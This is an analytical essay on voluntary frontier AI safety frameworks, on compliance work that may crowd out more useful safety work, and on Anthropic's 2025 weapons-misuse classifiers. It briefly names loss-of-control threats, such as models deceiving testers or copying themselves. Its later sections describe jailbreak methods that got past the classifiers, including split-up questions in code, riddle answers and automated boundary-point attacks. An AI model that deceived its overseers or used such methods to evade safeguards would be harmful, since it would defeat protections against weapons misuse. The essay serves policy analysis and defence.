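# Voluntary safety frameworks at frontier AI companies: their limits, and compliance effort spent on requirements that matter little

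## What voluntary frontier safety frameworks are and how they work

A frontier safety framework is a document describing how an AI company will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, but California has since required large developers to publish one.

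A "frontier developer" usually means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Where the frontier begins is partly a matter of convention. In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that only developers who train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) need a framework. A US executive order had used the same figure, and only a handful of companies came near it when the Federation wrote.

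The frameworks concern catastrophic risks; companies handle everyday harms such as bias or misinformation under other policies. In its first RSP, Anthropic (2023) described catastrophic risks as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and impossible without it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that three threats come up most often. A model could help malicious people make biological weapons. It could automate or strengthen cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. It could also do AI research at the level of a human expert and so speed up AI development, in which case new dangers might arrive faster than anyone can test for them. Some companies add loss of control, meaning a model that works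 against its developer's intentions, copies itself to other servers or deceives the people who test it. Google DeepMind includes misaligned models and harmful manipulation, while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

### The if-then mechanism

Most frameworks rest on an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before continuing. The "if" is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection. The clearest example involves weapons, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, contains every part of such a commitment.

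The reasoning starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal that introduced the idea of these frameworks, gives an example. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, and perhaps cause a pandemic. A model that walks would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols would give that expertise to many more people. Terrorists could get this help by tricking the public product into answering (a "jailbreak"), or by stealing the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and running the model without restrictions.

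Anthropic turned this worry into a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The comparison is with what the same people could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, which METR reproduces, uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline and requires "meaningful" assistance to a novice. Neither company put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic had a list of the specific abilities that would count, but treated it as sensitive.

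Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully evaluated. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for efficiency gains) or six months of accumulated improvements in technique. If so, staff had to assess the model comprehensively, ideally within about a month. They tested versions without safety training, because refusals would hide what the model could do, and they allowed for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. They also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round.

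Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, the company foresaw a long period in which it could neither show that a model was close to the threshold nor rule the risk out. This is the zone of ambiguity, in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

A model that crossed the CBRN-3 threshold required protections at ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic had to guard against misuse with several layers of defence, red-teaming (tests in which people play the attacker) and a way to fix new jailbreaks quickly. It also needed security strong enough to prevent theft by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, and it expected this to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees.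 The standard did not require protection against state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic.

Staff then set out the evidence in written reports, and the chief executive decided together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to see that the company carries out the policy. Before moving forward, they had to share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but they didn't need approval from either.

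If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use faster substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on a subject. If it could not do that, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the weakness was in security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model of equal or greater ability until the security standard was in place. The company thought these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

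Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, a model at the High capability level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development, which is a more demanding commitment. The four without conditions for halting development are those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

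### The safety buffer

A model's abilities improve during training and afterwards, as people find better prompts and attach better tools. A warning threshold set at the dangerous level would therefore trigger too late, so companies try to set it lower. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer.

Anthropic's first RSP set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so a model that reaches the warning threshold should still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If the company tests after every fourfold increase, a model just below the threshold at one test will have about two-thirds of the dangerous level of effective compute at the next, so the second test will catch it in time.

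Anthropic (2026) reports on its page of policy updates that its evaluations in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish" the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence anyway. The company relied on observation and rough estimates instead. In October 2024 it replaced the number in its policy with a request for informal forecasts. It judged the risk minimal as long as abilities grow smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

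A wide buffer means a company will often put expensive protections on a model that does not need them, and METR warned at the outset against evaluations that repeatedly produce false alarms. Narrowing the buffer saves that work but leaves the company little time to react if a model improves suddenly.

### Escape clauses

A company that stops scaling alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. METR recognised in 2023 that its proposal could increase risk in this way, and suggested that developers include an exception. A developer could keep scaling if it believed that the risk from others was unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other means of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

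Anthropic's equivalent clause, in a footnote to version 2.2 of its RSP, was less demanding. If another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to act. This is hard to reconcile with the first RSP, which excluded rivals' language models from the baseline for measuring risk to avoid a "race to the bottom". Version 3.0, of February 2026, reverses the logic by committing Anthropic to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it holds a clear lead.

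There is a good case for such clauses, since a pause protects nobody if it only changes which company is ahead. But they apply when competition is close, which is also when a company has the most to lose by pausing and is most tempted to use them. The company itself decides whether its rivals' conduct is bad enough to justify doing so.

### From one proposal to twelve frameworks

METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic write its RSP and published its own proposal on 26 September 2023, a week after that policy took effect. METR thought a good policy should name the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, and the procedures for catching early signs of them. It should also say what the developer will do if protections lag behind, up to and including a pause, and how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its commitments. METR thought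 wide adoption would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

Governments quickly took up the idea. The United Kingdom asked developers for their policies on "responsible capability scaling" before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and several, including DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published documents under that heading. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came later and had reached version 3.0 by the end of 2025. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish such frameworks, and four more have joined since.

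In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the frameworks, listed six signatories that had yet to publish one, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI, though Inflection had produced a paper for the British summit.

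The frameworks have grown since then, partly because of approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Five of the largest developers had issued new or fuller frameworks by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses companies' safety practices. The Institute still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

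### What the originators wanted

Holden Karnofsky developed the original idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes three goals behind the original idea.

One aim of these frameworks was to create a forcing function, a stated goal that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. If a company has declared that a model with certain abilities is unsafe without certain protections, it will try hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. Another aim was to build a testbed for regulation. Once several developers have adopted a protection, or agreed that it matters, legislators can more easily demand it of everyone. The last aim was a shared understanding of risk. Companies would tie their tests to concrete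 accounts of how harm could happen, and more people would know whether models were becoming dangerous.

Karnofsky lists a substantial voluntary pause in AI development as "not a core goal". He says that a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat under such policies, but that this was never a major part of the hope.

The documents of 2023 only partly support Karnofsky. METR's escape clause supports him, since nobody who expected companies to stop alone would have drafted it. But METR also wanted developers to be prepared to pause, and wrote that a policy might commit them to pausing indefinitely for the most extreme abilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP". The forum post *RSPs are pauses done right* recommended the policies to people campaigning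 for a pause. Karnofsky grants that readers could easily take the RSP for a binding promise to stop, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

He wrote this on the day Anthropic released the rewritten policy, after arguing for the change for about a year, so he has a stake in defending it. The disagreement is partly about how a promise to pause pushes a company to do safety work. If the embarrassment of missing a deadline is enough, the company can soften the promise and lose little. But if the company does the work because a missed deadline would stop its next model, the promise is necessary even though pausing was never the goal.

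### What "voluntary" means

Anthropic (2026) still calls the RSP "a voluntary framework" on a page it updated on 2 December 2026. In practice, this means the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can amend the text. Under the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts draft the risk assessments, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the final decision. The same two people propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy in under three years.

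For example, in 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It reported the lapse, said the delay had made the tests better, and extended the interval to six months. The reasoning may well have been sound, but Anthropic judged it internally, whereas a company under an outside regulator would have had to make the same case to the regulator.

Voluntary frameworks can still include checks on compliance. Anthropic's staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether the outcomes were good. Since February 2026 it has also published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, which periodically assess the overall danger from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the added transparency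 but notes that the roadmaps and reports still depend largely on self-reporting.

The Federation of American Scientists described a tension between the spirit of a framework and its text. Protections cost money, and a vague phrase such as "substantially increase the risk" lets a company that wants to avoid them interpret the wording in its favour. More exact wording makes this harder, but it can also lead developers to "check the boxes" on tests that soon go out of date instead of using their judgement. The Federation considered the early frameworks a clear improvement on having none, but feared that they might make government action look less urgent.

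A published framework is therefore weak evidence about conduct, and the same four questions apply to each case in which one came into play. Did the framework change what the company did, or would the company have taken the same step for commercial or legal reasons? Did the change matter for serious risk, or did staff spend their effort on a requirement that did little to reduce it? What did the framework leave out? Version 2.2 of the RSP, for example, set no threshold for cyberattacks and included only a commitment to continued assessment. Could an outsider answer these questions from evidence that the company did not select?

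## How a requirement can draw effort away from more important safety work

In the short run, a safety team has a fixed number of hours. If the company's framework requires a particular test or control, the hours for it must come from other safety work, from another part of the company or from new staff. Any harm to safety depends on where the hours come from.

A low-impact requirement takes real effort to fulfil but does little to reduce the risk of serious harm. Displacement occurs when a requirement takes staff, money or attention away from more useful safety work. Either can occur without the other. A company that hires people to fill in a useless form wastes money, but its other safety work continues. A valuable requirement can still cause displacement if it takes people away from more valuable safety work.

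### Karnofsky's argument

In his defence of Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues in detail that frameworks displace more important safety work. He begins by saying that the people who carry out a safety policy are often the company's safety-minded staff, who have other projects that should come first. Their time is limited, so hours spent on compliance may be taken from those projects.

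He adds that whoever writes a commitment has to guess which protections will matter later, in a field that changes fast. If the guess is correct, the commitment makes it harder for the company to do the wrong thing, but a mistaken guess can make it harder to do the right thing. Some requirements will therefore turn out to need a lot of work for a modest gain. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gave the example of security rules meant to stop a lone bioterrorist from stealing a model. He argued that anyone with the resources to steal, retrain and run a model probably has an easier way to build a weapon.

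Karnofsky expects such rules to divert safety staff from their priorities. He expects people who think a rule is unreasonable to focus on satisfying its wording and neglect its purpose. He also expects the rules to turn colleagues against the policy and then against safety work in general.

He concludes that companies should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", which includes lost revenue, delay and staff time. He says he does not value business goals for their own sake, but thinks that weighing them produces more safety in the end. He concedes that his answer might change if governments were willing to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required. As things are, he wants commitments that are ambitious, achievable and very likely to be worth the effort, and he has come to prefer vaguer ones. He told 80,000 Hours that these "sound worse, but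 they still have a lot of force" because people keep asking whether the company is meeting them.

Safety staff clearly have limited time, but the claim that they do much of the compliance work rests on Karnofsky's experience, mostly at one company. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that time spent on compliance is taken from more important safety work, since a company can also respond to a requirement by increasing its safety budget.

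### A worked example

In an invented example, a team has 20 staff-weeks to divide between a task that its framework lists and useful work that the framework does not list. Spending *a* weeks on the listed task reduces risk by 2√*a* points, and spending *b* weeks on the unlisted work reduces it by 6√*b* points. Because of the square roots, each additional week on either one adds less than the week before.

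The team scores highest when an extra week would add the same number of points on either kind of work. An extra week adds about 1/√*a* points on the listed task and 3/√*b* on unlisted work, and these are equal when *b* is nine times *a*. The best split is therefore 2 weeks on the listed task and 18 on unlisted work, which gives 28.3 points.

Now suppose a rule requires 15 weeks on the listed task, 13 more than the team would have chosen.

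| Situation | Listed weeks | Unlisted weeks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split of 20 weeks, no rule | 2 | 18 | 28.3 |
| Rule, no new staff | 15 | 5 | 21.2 |
| Rule, 6.7 weeks of new staff time | 15 | 11.7 | 28.3 |
| Rule, 13 weeks of new staff time | 15 | 18 | 33.2 |
| No rule, 13 weeks of new staff time | 3.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 |

With a fixed budget, the company achieves a quarter less risk reduction under the rule. If new staff cover all 13 extra weeks, the rule leaves the company safer than before. It does harm only if new staff cover fewer than about 6.7 of those weeks, which means it displaces more than about 6.3 weeks of other work. The listed task is equally unproductive in every case, so the harm comes from the work it displaces.

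By Karnofsky's measure, however, the fully staffed version of the rule is poor value per unit of business pain. It adds 4.9 points for 13 extra weeks of pay, whereas the team could have gained 8.0 points by using those weeks as it chose. But this comparison matters only if the company would have hired the extra people anyway. If it would have hired nobody, dropping the rule loses 4.9 points.

Some evidence suggests that requirements can enlarge a budget. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's security team asked for more staff immediately after the company adopted its RSP, and got them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) also treats the safety budget as something that can grow, using an economic model to ask whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research that makes models more capable. Safety starts with 5% of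 computing power in the model, so doubling its share would take only five percentage points from everything else. However, specialists are harder to reassign than chips. New hires need time to learn the company's systems, and hiring does not give senior managers more time.

### Why effort moves to what others can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out economists' standard model of this problem, in which an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests measure only basic skills.

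In the two-task version, the worker chooses how much effort to put into a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer pays a wage plus a bonus that rises with the measured result. When the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The C terms describe how tiring the worker finds each combination of tasks. The ratio of the C terms is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The formula therefore subtracts the value of the displaced work from the value of the work the bonus encourages. If the displaced work is worth more, the employer should offer no bonus, even for a useful task it can measure perfectly.

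The invented example fits this formula. The ratio is 1 if the budget is fixed, because each extra week on the listed task is taken from other work, and 0 if new staff do all the extra work. With 15 weeks spent on the listed task and 5 on unlisted work, another week on the listed task adds about 0.26 points, while another week on unlisted work would add 1.34.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why people who have their homes remodelled seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can easily check when the job is finished, but not how carefully the builder worked. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract is a flat fee, because a builder with a deadline bonus would put all their effort into speed.

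Embarrassment, outside scrutiny and increasingly the law push companies to comply with their frontier safety frameworks. Outsiders can see whether a company ran a listed evaluation much more easily than whether its researchers worked on the right problems, so this pressure should draw effort toward the evaluations, much as a wage contract draws effort toward the work it rewards.

The case for flexibility has a limit, because in this model a flat fee works only if the worker will do some useful work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom state this assumption explicitly for teachers. A company that already wants to reduce catastrophic risk resembles the conscientious teacher. If a company does only what others check, removing a requirement won't lead it to spend the time on more important safety work. Karnofsky largely agrees, writing that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility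 to do nothing", and that these policies mostly depend on companies having some people who take them seriously.

One remedy in the model is to give the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. An AI company could similarly set up a separate compliance team. This would protect researchers' time if the compliance work did not need their expertise. That may hold for record-keeping, but it is less likely for designing a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

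Pressure to comply can also make the required task itself less useful. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a less reliable guide once people make it a target. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. The scores rose but no longer measured what the pupils knew. An AI company could do something similar without cheating. If its framework required a model to refuse 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, engineers could train the model until it passed and learn little about how it handles other dangerous requests.

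### Safety clutter

Researchers in industries with decades of experience with safety requirements have found much activity with little visible connection to preventing harm. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", which is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", which is the actual prevention of injury. Organisations easily confuse the two, and because prevention is extremely difficult to measure, they offer evidence of activity instead.

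Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied the daily work of safety professionals in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior professionals every month for six months, and a researcher spent more than 240 hours observing work in the field. They found no work by these professionals that was directed at reducing safety risks to workers, even though the professionals' stated job is to prevent harm. The professionals often could not say what a task was for. Twelve people are too few to represent the profession, and engineers or line managers may have been controlling the physical hazards.

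Rae and other researchers introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but do not make operations safer. They traced it to duplicated activities, to rules applied where the hazard is absent, and to simple precautions that grow into elaborate procedures. *Safety clutter*, a June 2026 study of American construction by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, drew on three day-long discussions with 29 experts and about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. One electrician told the researchers, "I do a lot of paper rather than focusing on my actual work." A supervisor described a crew that heard about the same heat hazard in three meetings on one day, for one task.

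Raheemy and colleagues treat clutter as a fault in how people carry out an activity, so a safety briefing can be useful in one firm and wasteful in another. They distinguish waste that better design could remove from practices that are wrong or outdated however well people perform them. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) gives one example of a mistaken practice, which is using the total rate of recorded injuries as a guide to the risk of serious injuries.

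The construction workers also said that clutter builds up because managers add requirements quickly after an accident, often for everyone, and rarely have an occasion to remove them. Karnofsky's year-long effort to replace the old RSP is at least consistent with that account.

None of this establishes that clutter causes serious accidents, and Raheemy and colleagues say that a direct causal link needs more evidence. They recorded what workers and experts thought of each activity but did not test whether it prevented injuries. They also note that few safety practices have been rigorously evaluated. Without such evaluations, it is as hard to show that a company can safely drop a requirement as it is to defend keeping it.

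### Who decides that a requirement is low-impact?

The company that has to comply usually makes this judgement, and it has an interest in the answer. 80,000 Hours points out that Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success because his wife is a co-founder and the president of the company. He may still be right, but outsiders should look for evidence beyond his own statements.

In the invented example, suppose the listed task really yields 6√*a*, three times what the company believes. Acting on its own estimate, the company still spends 2 weeks on the task and gets 33.9 points in total. The rule requiring 15 weeks would raise this to 36.7 with no new staff. So the same rule can do harm or good, depending on a number that nobody can measure directly. The people who wrote the rule were guessing too, often years earlier and with less information, so a company's objection deserves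 consideration. The objection would be more persuasive if the company published its estimate of what the requirement achieves and said what the staff would do instead.

Another objection is that flexible rules invite motivated reasoning, a danger the Federation of American Scientists saw in vague wording. Karnofsky calls this worry "fair as far as it goes" but replies that strict rules distort judgement too. If a company would have to stop after finding that a model is dangerous, its staff will feel pressure not to reach that finding. Strictness alone therefore won't produce honest assessments, but it at least gives outsiders a definite claim to challenge. Critics may struggle to identify a breach of a vague rule because a company can satisfy it in so many ways.

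Outsiders also make plans based on commitments. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* compared a revisable promise to a website's pledge never to share private messages, which the owner amends before sharing them. The commenter also said that people in AI safety had made strategic mistakes because they believed Anthropic would achieve the security it had promised. Karnofsky answers that revision is slow and laborious, and that he wants it to stay somewhat difficult. He also thinks that a commitment nobody would keep under pressure misleads outsiders more than an honest statement of intentions. That is a reason to make fewer promises at the start, but it is less help to people who have already relied on an old one.

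Dull controls such as access reviews and backup drills can seem pointless for years and then prevent a disaster. Staff who judge these controls by ordinary days will underrate them, and Raheemy and colleagues warn that companies which cut too broadly may weaken real protection. In principle, staff can account for rare events by multiplying the harm a control would prevent by the chance of needing it. If the result is high, the control is not low-impact, however tedious it is. For AI catastrophes, though, neither number comes from experience. Karnofsky's argument does not favour exciting work over dull work either. One of his worries is that Anthropic's focus on preventing model theft led it to neglect "unsexy" general security.

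Paperwork can be useful even when it doesn't directly prevent harm. Rae and Provan argue that organisations need visible safety work to convince others that they are doing enough, without which they could not carry on their main business. A record of an evaluation may not make a model safer right away, but it gives an outside reviewer something to check.

### What companies disclose about staff time

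How much framework requirements displace more important safety work depends on how many hours safety staff spend on them and what the staff would otherwise do. No frontier company appears to have published information on either. Anthropic's 5 to 10% figure for security staff was a forecast and covered only one kind of work.

The closest measurements concern computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that about 6% of the company's research computing went to safety, but Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, dates that week to 13–20 July and adds Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. The share therefore does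 not measure the company's overall safety effort, nor does it separate work that the framework requires from work that researchers chose.

Publications are an even weaker guide to where effort goes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work concerned safety. A title does not show how many people worked on a project or for how long, and much compliance work never leads to a publication.

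Collecting better data seems feasible. According to IT之家, to measure how far AI has automated its research, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. The company could use a similar method to estimate how much safety work each framework requirement creates. To measure how much other work this displaces, it would also have to record whether new staff did the required work and which projects were delayed as a result.

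## Anthropic's 2025 safeguards against weapons misuse and model theft

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to have ASL-3 protections. This is the best-documented case of a safety framework changing what a company did. Anthropic published two long reports on the protections, and Karnofsky, who helped write one of them, later described the work behind them.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous. It had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the CBRN-3 weapons threshold. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, so the company began preparing stronger protections for the next model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 then did clearly better on such tasks, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. In one controlled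 trial, people with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it, compared with 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, according to a table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, so its RSP required ASL-3. The company called the step precautionary and kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

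### How the classifiers work

Anthropic already trained Claude to refuse to help with weapons, but in early 2025 anyone could find prompts online that defeated this kind of training in most models. The worst of these are universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject, giving the user something close to an unprotected model. Anthropic concentrated on them because it expected that a novice would need accurate answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to build a weapon.

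Anthropic's main new defence was a pair of separate language models, called classifiers, that check each conversation as it happens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic built them. Researchers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify a restricted chemical. A version of Claude without refusal training then writes questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and paraphrase this material, disguise some of it with known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the result.

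The input classifier checks the user's message. The output classifier checks Claude's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time estimating the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. In training, researchers label each complete answer as harmful or harmless and penalise the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate and that label. The classifier therefore learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening words. Early detection matters because the system cannot take back text the user has already read.

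At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic backed them up with slower checks on past conversations, rewards of up to $26,000 for people who reported universal jailbreaks, and contractors who looked for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

### What the tests found

For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions from a model protected by classifiers, for up to $15,000 each. After more than an estimated 3,000 hours, nobody had extracted answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But this prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A more practical version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and made the model 23.7% more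 expensive to run.

Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the results. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. They spent an average of 50 hours, and none took less than about 33. An automatic grader also told them when an answer contained enough correct detail, which is help a terrorist would lack. On one question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback.

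These results do not apply directly to the classifiers that protected Opus 4, which were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic reported mainly automated tests of the release version. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks, but this is weaker evidence of how well they block new ones. To respond quickly to new jailbreaks, Anthropic uses a language model to write many variations on a reported attack, and engineers retrain the classifier on them. In a trial on past attacks, this cut the success rate from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour, although putting it into service could take days.

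Attackers found general weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes people who scattered a forbidden question through computer code and told Claude to reassemble it. Others had Claude answer in riddles or code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. Anthropic's researchers replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single one that sees both sides of the exchange. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 on the old one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

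The final version is more clearly an improvement, at least in how much compute it uses. It first runs a check that takes very little compute on the numbers Claude has already computed while answering, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic and uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, although experts with automated tools had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

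### The work inside Anthropic

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes the work that many departments had to do besides inventing the classifiers. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's production systems, keep them reliable and cheap to run, and change those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose legitimate requests the classifiers had blocked, and decided which customers should get exemptions. Anthropic also had to get the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same classifiers under the same rules. Many of the people involved had other work and their own views about what was dangerous.

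Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without "something very much like the RSP". He thinks some teams would have made jailbreak resistance a priority and others wouldn't, so protection would have been weak. The policy gave everyone the same declared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work. Publishing a report added some pressure, because staff who wanted to loosen a safeguard knew they would have to explain it in the next update.

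The timing of the research gives this some independent support. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2025, over a year before Karnofsky's account, that they had done their work as part of the company's RSP commitments. But they also worked at Anthropic, and the company had other reasons to act, since an attack traced to Claude would be a commercial disaster. Nobody outside the company can check what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

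Karnofsky is much less sure that the result justified the effort. He feels "pretty uncertain" about this, and asks whether moderate protection on many subjects would have been better than strong protection on a few. He also concedes that the researchers might have spent their time on something more useful, although he notes that the project was fairly quick and produced something tangible. Both his praise and his doubts support his argument that frameworks can change what a company does but rigid ones may direct it toward the wrong work, so the doubts should not get extra weight as admissions against interest.

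### What a jailbreak costs a serious attacker

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on Karnofsky's post that "basically all models can be jailbroken with roughly 10 hours of effort." He thought someone serious about building a biological weapon would spend far longer than that on the rest of the project, so the safeguards were a minor inconvenience and an odd thing to list as a success. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

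Habryka's example turned out to be a jailbreak for chemical weapons, which the classifiers did not cover. A member of the team that found it replied that they had later got past the biology classifiers too, after roughly 40 person-hours of work, and that Anthropic had fixed the weakness once they reported it. That is close to the 50-hour average in the public challenge and about four times Habryka's estimate. His argument still holds, because a week of skilled work is a small part of a project that Anthropic itself expects to last weeks or months.

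The argument applies less well to the attackers Anthropic had in mind, who have basic technical training and no special talent for jailbreaking. Most people who answered the first question in the public challenge never finished. Failed attempts also leave traces, and another commenter pointed out that Anthropic can more easily catch an attacker who sends many queries.

Later evidence favours the attackers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that requires only the ability to query the model. On three Claude models from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it got 92 to 100% of the exchanges from 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest deployed classifier, while the models lost less than 5% of their ability. In 2025 Anthropic had been reassured that jailbreaks usually made the answers worse, but this method largely avoids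 that loss of quality. It does require a well-resourced attacker. Habryka himself mentions a universal jailbreak that took the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, many months of work.

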